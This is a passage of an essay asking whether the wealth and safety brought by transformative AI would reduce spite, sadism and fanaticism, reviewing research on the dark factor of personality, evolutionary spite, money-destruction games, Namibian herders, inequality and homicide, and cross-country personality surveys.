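# Whether Abundance, Security and Cognitive Enhancement Would Reduce Spite, Sadism and Fanaticism

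## What kinds of cruelty are at issue, and what would it mean for them to fade?

People hurt one another for different reasons, and greater wealth, safety or intelligence would affect some of those reasons more than others. Some cruelty seems to be a response to hard conditions, because people who lack money, fear attack or compete for rank may learn to harm others first, while some seems to be a lasting trait of particular people. The difference matters for any forecast of a much richer and safer future, especially one with cognitive enhancement, which means using technology to improve intelligence, memory or reasoning.

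Two men each attack a stranger. One is behind on his rent and wants the stranger's wallet. The other wants to see the stranger frightened and in pain. If both men had a secure income for life, the robber would lose his reason to attack anyone, since he would be risking prison for money he no longer needed. The tormentor would still have his reason, and he might be better placed to act on it because he would have more free time, more privacy and the money for a good lawyer.

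### Why the question arose

Writers on the long-term future gave the question its present form when they asked what people would do with the wealth from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If such AI made people very rich, they might soon satisfy their ordinary wants, since a person can eat only so many meals. They would then spend the rest on whatever they still wanted, so a motive that accounts for very little spending today could account for a large share later. Most people's remaining wants might be harmless or generous, but a few people might want someone else to suffer. The argument depends on cruel wants being harder to satisfy than ordinary ones, which is not obvious, because a grudge against one neighbour, for example, may also be satisfied eventually.

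Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) argues that Hitler, Mao and Stalin shared a recognisable set of personality traits, and that people with such traits often reach high office. Advanced technology would let these people do more harm. In the worst case, a dictator or a small inner circle would use AI to gain permanent control of the world, leaving nobody to check the ruler's sadism. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader risks, such as great power war, is fairly weak, and they blame many of the world's biggest problems on incompetence and indifference. They also propose screening leaders and studying genetic selection against the traits, measures that would matter less if prosperity reduced the traits anyway. Later writers extended the concern to ideological fanatics.

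### Spite, sadism and the dark traits

Spite is the willingness to accept harm or loss in order to make someone else worse off. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, asked people in a questionnaire whether they would take a punch if it meant that someone they disliked would receive two. Sadism is enjoyment of another's suffering for its own sake, and it may involve no sacrifice. The same questionnaire tested for it with statements such as "Hurting people would be exciting".

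Spite and sadism often go together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadism* describes a laboratory game in which players could blast an innocent opponent with noise. People with any of the dark personality traits under study used the blast when it took no effort, but only the sadists used it when they first had to finish a tedious counting task. By the definitions above, those sadists were also acting spitefully, since they put up with a boring task to make a stranger worse off.

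Plenty of behaviour looks sadistic but isn't. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) gives the example of spectators at a bullfight, who may enjoy an impressive performance and simply not care about the bull. Buhler also criticises some questionnaires for counting people as sadistic if they have humiliated others "to keep them in line", when they may have wanted only control. This distinction affects what abundance could do, because a spectator who likes the performance might be just as happy with a bloodless one, whereas a sadist would miss the bull's suffering.

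Buhler defines sadism more broadly than usual, to include anyone who wants another person to suffer because they think the person deserves it, even if they take no pleasure in it. That wish is better treated separately from sadism, since someone who holds it has a reason for it and may be horrified when innocent people suffer. Philosophers call this reason retributivism, the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself.

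Malevolence, a broader term, means high levels of traits such as psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt, often with impulsiveness), narcissism (inflated self-importance), Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), sadism and spitefulness. Althaus and Baumann treat it as a matter of degree. Many people enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap, but very few would enjoy watching him tortured.

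People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) attributes this overlap to a single underlying tendency, the dark factor or D, much as psychologists attribute the correlation between scores on mental tests to general intelligence. Someone high in D pursues his own benefit while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", and holds beliefs that justify this, for instance that the world is a competitive jungle. A psychopath may hardly notice the harm he does, a Machiavellian notices it but does not care, and a sadist seeks it out because he enjoys it.

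On this definition, the benefit can be pleasure or a feeling of superiority as well as money or status. So abundance could take away a man's reasons for stealing without lowering his D, which could then show itself in other ways. Even if D fell, sadism might not fall as much. Horsten and colleagues estimated D from sets of four traits and compared the results with an estimate from sixteen. The sets that included sadism matched the sixteen-trait estimate slightly less closely than most (a median correlation of 0.89, where most other traits gave 0.90 or more). The gap is very small, but it fits the idea that sadism contains something beyond the common core.

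Ideological fanaticism differs from spite and sadism because it consists partly of beliefs. It combines dogmatic certainty, a division of the world into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any violence for the cause. The combination is more dangerous than its parts, because a believer who admits doubt can change his mind, one who does not hate an enemy camp has little motive for mass harm, and one who hates but refuses violence will not kill his enemies. A fanatic need not be malevolent in the sense above, and many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning.

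### Baumeister's four roots

The psychologist Roy Baumeister traces cruelty to four root causes: desire for material gain, threatened egotism, idealism and sadism. *Human Evil* (Baumeister, 2020) compares these causes from the victim's point of view, by what might make the attack stop. The comparison applies well to abundance, which in effect offers everyone material goods in return for not attacking.

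Abundance would work best against cruelty committed for material gain, because a man who wants money will usually stop when he has it. How much cruelty this would remove is less clear. In *The Dark Side of High Self-Esteem*, Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996) reviewed research on aggression and crime and concluded that only a minority of violence is a rational attempt to secure material rewards. They point out that wars harm both sides and that most crimes bring in little money. The low return from crime is weaker evidence than it seems, because a desperate man may rob someone for forty dollars and still be doing it for the money.

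According to the same review, threatened egotism is the most common source of violence. Someone has a very high opinion of himself, another person or an event challenges it, and he turns his anger outward, perhaps to avoid lowering that opinion. Baumeister notes that such an attacker may stop once his pride is satisfied. But wealthy people can still be insulted, and growth cannot raise everyone's rank, because rank is a positional good, whose value depends on having more of it than others. Safety from violence and ruin might help somewhat. Buhler quotes a review of research on revenge that found vengeful people often feel less safe than others do. That review treats this as evidence that people do not seek revenge for protection, but the finding is also consistent with insecurity making people vengeful. Cognitive enhancement might help someone see himself more accurately and have less to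 defend, or it might give him more grounds for conceit.

Idealists are harder to deal with, because they believe that they are doing good and often that their cause requires the victim's death. Motives do mix, and Baumeister observes that some crusaders went for adventure and others hoped to get rich, while many sincerely thought they were doing God's work. Abundance would have kept the fortune hunters at home, but the sincere crusaders would have needed a different view of God or of the infidel to stay. Better reasoning might change such views where money would not, because a conviction can rest on false claims.

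There is almost nothing to offer a sadist in place of cruelty, because the victim's suffering is what he wants. Buhler cites studies in which children who enjoyed torturing animals were likely to have been abused themselves, so a safer world might produce fewer sadists by protecting children, without changing those who are already adults. More intelligence would help an existing sadist get what he wants unless his desires were also changed through moral enhancement, the use of technical means to alter motives or emotions so that people behave better.

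Baumeister does not expect any of the four roots to disappear soon. He places his hopes in self-control, which keeps people from acting on their impulses and is weakened by alcohol and strong emotion. People with better self-control would do less harm even if they wanted to do as much. This is plausible for people who are drunk or enraged, but much less reassuring about people who are cruel, grandiose and free of guilt. Althaus and Baumann think such people are probably more dangerous when they are *not* impulsive, because they avoid prison and diagnosis and can wait until they are in charge.

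### What could fade

Someone who predicts that cruelty will fade may have any of four changes in mind.

Cruelty could fade in four ways. A particular person may stop wanting to hurt others. The level of a trait such as sadism may fall in the population, which can happen without anyone changing if each generation scores lower than the one before. Harmful acts may become rarer because people no longer need what they would gain from them, or because they expect to get caught. Or people may lose the power to do harm, as prisoners do, while still wanting to do it as much as ever.

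It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these changes for evidence of another. Crime figures count acts, so a country could halve its assaults through better policing and street lighting without changing anyone's motives. Personality questionnaires measure traits, but only as far as people answer honestly, which Althaus and Baumann think a clever malevolent person would not do.

A fall in the average can also leave many people with extreme scores. Suppose that scores on some dark trait follow a bell curve, and that better conditions lower everyone's score by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). The share of people more than three standard deviations above the old average then drops by about half, from roughly 0.13 to 0.07 per cent. In a population of eight billion, their number would fall from nearly eleven million to just over five million. Whether that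 is tolerable depends on what each of them can do. Most cruel people today can harm few people beyond their families and workplaces. If technology gives individuals far more power, the harm from those who remain could grow even as the trait, the acts and the number of people with the motive all decline.

### Circumstances or disposition

The circumstances view holds that malevolence is mainly a response to scarcity, threat and competition for status. A study led by Ingo Zettler, one of the psychologists who worked on D, gives this view some support. It found that D was higher in countries and US states that had seen more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about twenty years earlier. The University of Copenhagen's *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* (2025) describes the relation as moderate. In it, Zettler argues that individuals learn to think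 of themselves first where people break rules without consequences and many live badly. He concludes only that personality is "not just something we are born with".

The disposition view holds that malevolence is mainly a stable trait that persists when circumstances improve. Moshagen and colleagues report that people's rank order in D stayed largely the same over four years, and that initial D predicted differences in specific dark traits at the end. Althaus and Baumann add that genes influence these traits and that malevolence has no established treatment.

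Zettler contributed to both bodies of work, and they do not contradict each other. A stable rank order means that the people who scored highest still score highest, even if everyone's scores have changed. If a whole population became kinder by the same amount, the order would stay the same, just as children in a well-fed generation grow taller than their parents while the tall families remain the tall ones. The disposition view needs evidence that people's scores stay stable when their conditions change a great deal, which four years of stable ranks cannot provide.

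The circumstances view can be overstated in a similar way. Horsten and colleagues found that the sets of three or four traits that best matched the common core tended to include a scale called Frustralia, meant to capture amorality caused by frustration. This does not show that frustration is central to malevolence, because a questionnaire cannot show what caused the attitudes it records. The sample item they give, on whether the ends always justify the means, also does not mention frustration.

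A view between these two is that people differ in their traits, and conditions determine how far those traits show. *Does witnessing multitasking impact turnover and conflict*, a study of office life, draws on a version of this view called trait activation theory. According to this theory, threatening situations bring out harmful traits that otherwise stay inactive, and people with different personalities perceive different things as threats. Althaus and Baumann also accept that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation.

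The three views lead to different expectations about a rich and safe world. If circumstances are the main cause of dark traits, those traits should decline, perhaps with a delay of a generation, because people who grew up in hard times would still act on what they learned there. If disposition is the main cause, robbery should become rare but sadism should not. On the intermediate view, cruel behaviour could drop quickly and return just as quickly in a crisis. It might return even without one, since a colleague's success can be enough to threaten a narcissist, and there is no reason to expect abundance to make such success less common.

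## Does spite come from scarcity, or from rivalry that abundance would leave in place?

On the circumstances view, malevolence comes from both scarcity and competition for status, but abundance would affect the two differently. Suppose a herder drives off his neighbour's cattle because there is too little grass for both herds. A few years of good rain would end the quarrel. If he does it because he wants the biggest herd in the valley, good rain would give both men more cattle, but he would still want to be ahead. Because the two cases look the same from outside, biologists and economists have tried to separate them by asking when harming a rival is advantageous, and whether people do it even when it isn't.

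### When harming a rival pays

Natural selection should tend to eliminate spite, because an animal that bears a cost to hurt another has less left for its own offspring and gets no obvious benefit in return. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how spite could spread anyway, using a rule he had devised for altruism. *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (Gardner, 2004) presents the rule, which is that selection favours a behaviour when RB > C. C is the cost to the actor, B is the benefit to the recipient, and R is their relatedness, meaning how much more genetically alike they are than two average members of the population. Harm makes B negative, so RB can be positive only if R is negative too, which means the victim must be less related to the attacker than average.

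That condition is easy to meet in a small population. The attacker's relatedness to the whole population, himself included, averages zero. His relatedness to himself is 1, so his relatedness to the other N − 1 members must add up to −1, or −1/(N − 1) each. Multiplying this by a harm of −D gives D/(N − 1), the benefit to the attacker of harming one rival.

Ordinary competition leads to about the same figure. Suppose animals compete for a fixed number of nesting sites, and one of them lowers a rival's chances by 10 units at the expense of 1 unit of its own. The rival's loss is divided equally among the other competitors, including the attacker. With three competitors, the attacker gains 5 units and comes out 4 ahead. With eleven, it gains 1 and breaks even. With 101, it gains only 0.1 and ends up 0.9 behind. Spite of this kind therefore benefits the attacker only in small, closed contests.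 Even with three competitors, the bystander does better than the attacker, because it also gains 5 units and loses nothing.

Hamilton considered spite a curiosity because he thought it could evolve only in very small populations, which tend to die out. He called it merely the "final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argued that the conditions are less restrictive, because they depend on how many individuals compete with one another, which can be a handful even in a very large species. Males of some fig wasps compete for mates inside the fig where they hatched, and some have jaws that can behead a rival. Their fighting gets much fiercer as the number of males in the fig falls. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, tested the idea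 on bacteria and found that selection favoured spiteful strains more when competition was local than when it was global.

Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, accept the arithmetic but deny that it describes spite. They argue that an attacker who gains more than he loses is being selfish, however nasty the method, and that evolution can favour real spite only if the attacker targets victims less closely related to him than the individuals who benefit from the reduced competition. Some bacteria seem to do this by releasing poisons that kill others of their own species but not their kin. Releasing the poison can kill the cell that made it.

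The objection is partly encouraging where people are concerned. If harming a rival is useful because it improves the attacker's chances in a small contest, then opening up the contest or adding places removes the reason for it. But a motive can outlast the conditions that produced it. People who have plenty of food still crave sugar, and a taste for seeing rivals fail could likewise persist in someone with nothing to gain from it. The evolutionary account offers a possible origin for such a taste, but finding out how quickly it would respond to better conditions requires evidence of how people behave.

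### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

In the joy-of-destruction game, which the economists Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced in 2009, two anonymous players each receive some money and decide whether to destroy part of the other's. Destroying it earns them nothing, and in many versions they must pay a fee to do it. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the experiments and cites a meta-analysis in which people destroyed money about 30 per cent of the time when given the chance. The rate depends heavily on whether players can hide what they did. In the original experiment, it was 8.5 per cent when victims would know who was to blame and nearly 40 per cent when the money might also have vanished by chance.

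Much of this destruction comes from fear. In a variant called the first-strike game, two players build up earnings over several rounds, and either can pay to knock out the other, who then loses his earnings and cannot hit back. The destruction rate was 77.8 per cent when both players had this power and zero when only one did. In a simpler version by Simunovic and colleagues, about half of the players struck when both could, compared with 4 per cent when only one could. When the researchers added a way to block an attack, most of the people who had struck first chose to block instead. These players mainly wanted to avoid being hurt, and a safer world would give them that.

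A few people do seem to want the harm itself. Jeon and Mago report two experiments in which one player could destroy money without any risk to himself, and 11 and 15.5 per cent of players did so. But destruction was free in the experiment with the 11 per cent figure. Those players were nasty, but they hadn't shown that they would pay to do harm, so they don't quite count as spiteful in the sense used here. It is also hard to know how far destroying a few coins in a laboratory predicts willingness to ruin a neighbour.

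### Herders on good and bad land

In the best-known test of whether scarcity makes people spiteful, herders in southern Namibia played the game. *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) reports that destruction was about twice as common where grazing was poor. An earlier version, *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013), gives the details. The researchers recruited 120 people, half from an area that grew 400 to 800 kilograms of plant matter per hectare and half from one that grew less than 100. Each player received 10 Namibian dollars, when a day's wage was about 40, and could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of an anonymous partner's.

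In the poor area 40 per cent of players destroyed money, compared with 23.3 per cent in the richer one. One strength of the comparison is that all the players shared an ethnic group, language and constituency. Another is that the difference in grazing came from the type of soil, not from spiteful people ruining the land. As far as the researchers could tell, spiteful people had not moved to the poor area either, since newcomers need permission to settle and the places in the study had seen no migration for ten years.

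The gap is still less certain than the percentages make it look, because it is 24 people against 14. The researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a 0.04 probability of a gap at least that large by chance alone. A two-sided test would double this to about 0.08. They also compared only two areas, and any two areas differ in unmeasured ways.

Suppose the gap is real. It could come from need, from fear or from rivalry, and the study has something to say about each.

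Need does not explain the gap between the areas well. Herds were somewhat smaller in the poor area, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for herd size, and they concluded that low income alone could not account for it. Destroying a partner's money also did nothing to relieve a herder's own need.

Fear is a slightly better explanation. A quarter of the players expected their partner to destroy their money, and four in five of those destroyed the partner's. But the herders on poor land were no more suspicious than the others, since the published percentages imply that 15 people in the poor area and 16 in the richer one expected this. The herders on poor land were more likely to act on their suspicions (93 per cent against 69), and more likely to destroy money when they had no such suspicion (22 per cent against 7). That last difference is the clearest sign of ill will in the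 study, though it rests on ten people in the poor area and three in the richer one.

Even the fearful players may have been thinking about rank. A player who is sure that her partner will destroy 5 dollars of hers expects to end with 5 dollars to his 9 if she does nothing. If she destroys his money too, she expects both to end with 4. Doing so costs her a dollar and protects none of her money, but it stops him from finishing ahead. (She may also want to punish him, and her choice in the game would look the same.) Prediger and colleagues suggest that people who struggle to make a living may come to see others as competitors and worry more about falling behind. If they are right, scarcity and rivalry are not really alternative explanations, because hardship is one of the things that make people care about rank.

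### Scarcity without spite

The same herders also played a game that rewarded cooperation. In groups of three, each player could put some of his 10 dollars into a common fund that paid every member half a dollar for each dollar put in. Players on poor land gave 47 per cent of their money and players on good land 44.5 per cent, a difference too small to mean anything, so scarcity hadn't made people less willing to help each other.

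The 38 people who destroyed money gave slightly more to the common fund on average than the others did, and only one of them gave nothing. This makes it hard to sort people into spiteful and kind. It suggests that many of them treated the destruction game as a contest and the common fund as a joint project. Contributions were also lower in sessions that began with the destruction game, at 3.86 dollars compared with 5.30.

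Other research on scarcity has produced mixed results. Prediger and colleagues cite two experiments in which people took less from a shared resource when it ran short, and one in which Colombian water users became less cooperative after severe shortages. These experiments measured restraint and greed, not willingness to pay to cause someone else a loss. Jeon and Mago describe a more comparable study of Syrian refugees, in which people from camp districts with fewer facilities were more likely to destroy others' money. But they also describe work by Nigus and colleagues that found more destruction in places with better access to markets, particularly where religious norms or community punishment were weak. Places with better market access are usually more prosperous, so if the finding holds up, getting richer could weaken some restraints on spite even as it removes some causes.

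Extreme scarcity may be different. Prediger and colleagues mention research in rural Tanzania by the economist Edward Miguel, who found that more elderly women were murdered as witches, typically by relatives, after floods and droughts had destroyed crops. Abundance ought to prevent almost all such killings, since they relieve a starving household of someone it struggles to feed. But they are weak evidence about spite, because the killers stood to gain.

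### Burning a winner's money

To find out whether rivalry would outlast scarcity, it is better to study people who lack nothing, and put some of them ahead of the rest, than to study hungry people. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment that did roughly this. According to the magazine Reason (2002), groups of four started with nearly equal sums and played a computerised gambling game, during which two of them received extra cash and everyone knew about it. Each player could then spend his own money to "burn" some of the others' anonymously. Innovations Report's *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners* says that 62 per cent did so.

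Zizzo and Oswald found that players with more money or a higher rank lost more money to burning. They also found that raising the price of burning by 10 per cent usually reduced the amount burned by less than 10 per cent, so players spent more in total on burning as it became more expensive.

Some of these players may have burned others' money because they expected others to burn theirs. Zizzo's *Fear the Evil Eye* weakened that motive by letting everyone decide but carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decision, so no player could both burn others' money and have their own burned. Almost half of the players still chose to burn money, and together they chose to eliminate about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. About three in four appeared to want ranks to be more equal.

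People who lack nothing will pay to bring others down, at least when the sums are small. Their motive may not be envy, though. The richer players had received some of their money as a gift, and many of those who burned others' money, especially those who had done badly, cared about whether others deserved what they had. Someone who burns an undeserved windfall may be protesting against the rules. Later experiments reviewed by Jeon and Mago partly support this reading. In one by Gangadharan and colleagues, poorer players burned less when they had a way to move up, particularly through effort rather than luck. In another, by Grosch and Rau, workers who went unpaid under a discriminatory rule destroyed more of their colleagues' earnings than workers who went unpaid under fairer rules, although the colleagues had nothing to do with the rule.

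But fairness cannot be the whole explanation. In an experiment by Jauernig and colleagues, players competed and then had the chance to destroy each other's money. Winners treated losers more harshly than losers treated one another. The winners had no injustice to correct and nobody to catch up with, so they must have had some other motive, and winning did not satisfy it.

### What growth cannot supply

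The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that economic growth can satisfy only some wants. A richer country can build more houses and grow more food, but it cannot give everyone the house with the best view or the most senior job in the firm. These are positional goods, and as people grow richer they have more money to bid for them. Robert Frank, another economist, extended the point to arms races in spending. If one family buys a grander house to impress the neighbours, the neighbours have to buy grander houses too, and they all take on bigger mortgages without changing their rank.

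A limited good can lead to harm when people want it because others can't have it. Only this kind of want turns other people's losses into gains, and abundance doesn't remove it. If there are forty lakeside plots and a family wants one because it likes swimming, it has no reason to care who owns the other thirty-nine, and a new lake would help. If it wants the plot because the neighbours can't have one, a new lake would make things worse.

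Abundance might still lower the stakes. In the evolutionary example, the harm was worth 10 units because losing a nesting site is a disaster. Among people, rank has often brought food, protection and better prospects for one's children, so a man who fell in rank could lose nearly everything. If everyone has these things anyway, someone who loses a contest for promotion is disappointed but still secure. Suppose this cuts the value of the same harm from 10 to 2. Even with only three competitors, the attacker's share is then 1, which only offsets what he loses by attacking. Sabotage therefore brings him no net gain, even though there are no more top jobs than before.

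Abundance might also lower the cost of attacking. A lawsuit to torment a neighbour would ruin an ordinary household but barely trouble a millionaire. If costs fall as fast as stakes, the balance between them stays the same. The money-burning results are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that when harm gets cheaper, the amount of harm rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls. But those results come from students spending small sums, and they cover a narrow range of prices.

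### Inequality and homicide

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson argued that rivalry matters more than scarcity. Many killings start as a quarrel between two men over something trivial, such as an insult in a bar, which neither can let go without losing face. In their view, men risk such fights more readily where winners get far more than losers do, and inequality therefore predicts homicide better than poverty does. If so, a country could become much richer without becoming much less violent, as long as inequality stayed as high.

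The trouble lies in what counts as measuring poverty. Imagine two towns with an average income of 30,000. In one, everybody earns close to the average. In the other, a fifth of the people earn 6,000 and the rest earn 36,000. If the second town has more murders, inequality will seem to predict murder and average income will seem to predict nothing. Yet the second town is also the only one with poor people in it. Critics have raised this objection against many comparisons between countries, which allowed for average income but had no separate measure of how many people were poor. (Zettler's data on the dark factor have a similar limitation, since they combine inequality with poverty, corruption and violence.)

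A better test would follow places where every income rose by the same proportion, so that poverty fell while inequality, as researchers usually measure it, stayed the same. A fall in homicide would suggest that poverty had caused much of it, while no change would make Daly and Wilson's case much stronger. Such places are rare because growth nearly always changes how income is distributed. Policing, alcohol use and the age of the population also change with growth, and these can affect homicide too.

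Even a clear result would not settle the question about spite, because a man who kills over an insult may only want to restore his reputation, as in Baumeister's account of threatened egotism. But if Daly and Wilson are even partly right, the homicide research gives us reason to think that rivalry can lead people to kill, as well as to destroy a few pounds of someone else's money in a laboratory.

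### Would rivalry grow as scarcity recedes?

David Althaus, who wrote the 2020 essay on malevolent leaders with Baumann, has conceded in an online discussion of fanaticism that zero-sum status games "could become more prevalent" as scarcity recedes. He resisted using the United States as evidence because, although it is very rich and its politics are bitter, it is also highly unequal and has weaker safety nets than most other liberal democracies. Its bitterness may therefore owe more to insecurity than to the boredom of people who have everything. This seems right, and the same problem applies to almost any other example, because no society has yet been both rich and secure for all its members.

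Althaus's concession could mean that rivalry would take up a larger *share* of people's lives only because other worries had gone. A retired man who spends his mornings feuding with his bowls club may be no more quarrelsome than he was at forty, when he had a job and three children to feed. This kind of increase is close to inevitable if people keep caring about rank at all. The concession could also mean that rivalry would grow in absolute terms, so that people harmed each other more than before, but that would need some further cause.

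One possible cause is that growth widens gaps. If one farmer earns 10,000 and another 20,000, and both become ten times richer, the second still earns twice as much, but the gap grows from 10,000 to 100,000. Jeon and Mago describe Kebede and Zizzo's money-burning experiment with Ethiopian farmers, in which absolute differences in income drove destruction more than relative ones did. If that held everywhere, growth shared in equal proportions would make envy worse. But this is one experiment in one place, and an income gap large enough to buy a second ox in rural Ethiopia may matter more than a larger gap between two people who already own everything they can use.

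A common reply to this worry is that a rich society can support many separate status ladders. Someone who will never be wealthy or famous can be the best baker in town, or respected among people who restore old tractors. With enough ladders, most people could stand fairly high on one they care about.

Adding more status ladders might create more feuds. Each ladder would have fewer people competing on it, and in evolutionary terms, harming a rival brings the most benefit in small contests. One of three sopranos who want the solo in a village choir has a good deal to gain by spoiling a rival's performance, while a singer competing with a million others gains nothing. *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans*, by West, Gardner and colleagues, makes a related point using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. It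 finds that competition among the people who interact can weaken selection for cooperation.

The reply succeeds, if at all, because people can leave one contest for another. The village soprano has a motive for sabotage only as long as this solo matters a great deal to her and she can't get another. If she can join a different choir next week, or take up something else where people will admire her, she gains much less from a rival's failure. So having many status ladders helps only if people can move between them and care about more than one. The reply is weakest here, because someone obsessed with beating one particular person will not accept success at something else as a substitute.

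Greater equality could help in a different way, by giving people less to resent. The money-burning experiments partly support this, since richer players lost more. But equal incomes would not make people equal in looks, talent or reputation. The Namibian players each began with 10 dollars, yet about a third of them paid to put someone else behind. Fair rules and a real chance of moving up look more promising than equal amounts of money. So does protection from attack, since removing the other player's power to strike had one of the largest effects of any change made to these games.

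## Do richer and safer conditions make people less malevolent?

Abundance might change people's characters, or it might only remove some of the occasions for cruelty. We can't tell which from a game that lasts an afternoon, because it records a single decision. Psychologists have mostly studied character by comparing countries. People in poor and violent countries tend to describe themselves as slightly more callous and exploitative than people in rich and orderly ones, but these countries also differ in many other ways. Only a few studies have randomly assigned people to receive money or better care, and their results depend a good deal on what people received and when.

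### A survey of 1.8 million people

Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in “dark” personality across countries*, made the largest comparison of this kind, using answers from 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and a separate sample of 144,576 people across the 50 US states. Everyone had filled in a questionnaire about the dark factor, D, on a website that gives visitors feedback on their personality. They rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Most people deserve respect". New Atlas' *Societal corruption and inequality linked to toxic personality traits* describes two versions of the questionnaire, with 16 and 70 statements, which ran from 2019 to 2024. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, reports that the study used a short version and checked each person's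 stated country against the location of their internet connection.

The researchers measured conditions using figures for corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide from 2000 to 2004. They chose this period, about twenty years before the survey, to capture conditions that could have shaped people as they grew up. They combined the four measures into one score using principal component analysis, which weights related measures so that a single number captures as much of their variation as possible.

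Places with worse scores had higher average D, and the link was stronger among younger respondents. This fits the idea that childhood conditions matter, since someone aged 25 in 2022 was five in 2002, while someone aged 60 was 40.

The University of Copenhagen calls the relation moderate, while Dolan calls the effects small, and the difference matters for any forecast. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.1 small and one of 0.3 moderate. Suppose, for illustration, that bad conditions do cause high D, and that a country moves from one standard deviation worse than the average country to one standard deviation better. With a correlation of 0.1, its people's average D would eventually fall by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the share of them scoring above the old average would fall from half to 42 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, the average would fall by three-fifths of a standard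 deviation, and the share would fall to 27 per cent.

In the earlier bell-curve example, a fall of a fifth halved the number of people with extreme scores only because everyone's score dropped by the same amount. The study does not show that scores would drop evenly. The average could fall because ordinary people became a little less cynical, while the cruellest people did not change.

It is also hard to predict the effects of abundance from the index, because abundance would directly remove only one of its four parts, poverty. The researchers' explanations rely more on the other three. According to New Atlas, they think people at risk of exploitation become selfish to protect themselves, and people who see others behave badly come to think bad behaviour is normal and justified. Growth would not by itself stop officials from taking bribes. The researchers found the same relation with a different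 index, built from rule violations such as tax evasion and political fraud, so honest government may matter as much as money.

There were plenty of exceptions. BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science* mentions Zambia, which had bad conditions but very low D, and Singapore, which had good conditions but high D. South Korea also scored quite high. Singapore and South Korea are hard for the circumstances view to explain, because both went from poverty to wealth within living memory, which should have lowered D. But these exceptions can't refute an average trend, and the questionnaire may not work the same way in East Asia as in Europe.

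### What a comparison of countries can hide

Zettler told BBC Science Focus that the study could not examine the effects of change because it only observed correlations. Its results could therefore be accurate even if bad conditions don't make people worse. Suppose ruthless people had taken over a country's courts and police by 1980, and their children inherited their temperament. The country would have been corrupt in 2002 and had a high average D in 2022, even if corruption had no effect on anyone's personality. The twenty-year gap between the measurements rules out only the possibility that attitudes in 2022 caused conditions in 2002.

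Living conditions and malevolence may well influence each other. Dolan (2026), in *Mapping the dark triad*, describes a study by Craig Neumann and colleagues of more than 200,000 people in 75 countries. Citizens of autocracies reported the most malevolent traits and citizens of full democracies the fewest. Neumann's team suggests that harsh regimes are associated with harsher citizens, who then support harsh leaders.

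The respondents were also self-selected, not randomly sampled. They had internet access, some spare time and an interest in dark personalities, and in a poor country such people may be much richer and more urban than their neighbours. The researchers did not know how long respondents had lived in a place, so they treated someone who had recently moved to Copenhagen as having been shaped by Danish society.

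People in different countries may also use the answer scale differently. The scale ran from 1 to 5, and every country's average was below the midpoint of 3. Someone who ticks boxes at random averages about 3, so careless answers make a country look more malevolent. If attentive people average 2.2 in two countries, but 5 per cent of respondents answer at random in the first and 15 per cent in the second, the countries' averages will be 2.24 and 2.32. Quality checks catch some careless respondents but probably not all of them. A habit of choosing the middle option has a similar effect, and earlier research found it to be more common in Asia. That could explain part of the high scores in China, Japan and South Korea. In a different study of 49 countries, by the psychologist Peter Jonason and colleagues, China was the only one of the high-scoring Asian countries to come near the top, and only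 for one trait.

A statement can also mean different things in different places. For example, a nurse in a city full of beggars may disagree with the item that it is hard to see someone suffering, because she sees suffering every day and has had to get used to it, while a man in a quiet suburb may agree because he hardly ever sees any.

The questionnaire is still useful. Hilbig et al. (2022) note that D predicts many kinds of behaviour in which people gain at others' expense. But a questionnaire can rank people within one country correctly and still give a misleading comparison between two countries whose people use the scale differently.

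Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz asked 2,568 young people in 23 countries to roll a die in private and report the result, with more money for higher numbers. Nobody else could see the roll, but a group that reports far more high numbers than chance would produce must include liars. Dolan reports that participants claimed higher numbers in countries with more political fraud, tax evasion and corruption. This supports the idea that people adapt their honesty to what they see around them. It is weaker evidence about malevolence, because lying to a researcher for a little extra money doesn't hurt anyone in particular.

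Schulz also compared Americans with Moroccans and found them about equally willing to cooperate fairly. The Moroccans were less likely to expect fairness from others, so they cooperated less in order to protect themselves. If much of the difference between countries comes from this kind of distrust, a safer society could improve people's conduct quite quickly, but mainly by reassuring people who had never wished anyone harm.

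### Harsh surroundings and comfortable narcissists

*Scientists identify ecological factors that predict dark personality traits across 48 countries* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Jonason, Dritjon Gruda and Mark van Vugt that fits poorly with a simple version of the circumstances view, in which any kind of hardship strengthens dark personality traits. They had scores from 11,504 people, largely university students, on the Dirty Dozen, a twelve-statement questionnaire about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They compared each country's average scores with conditions there during its respondents' early childhood, later childhood and adolescence.

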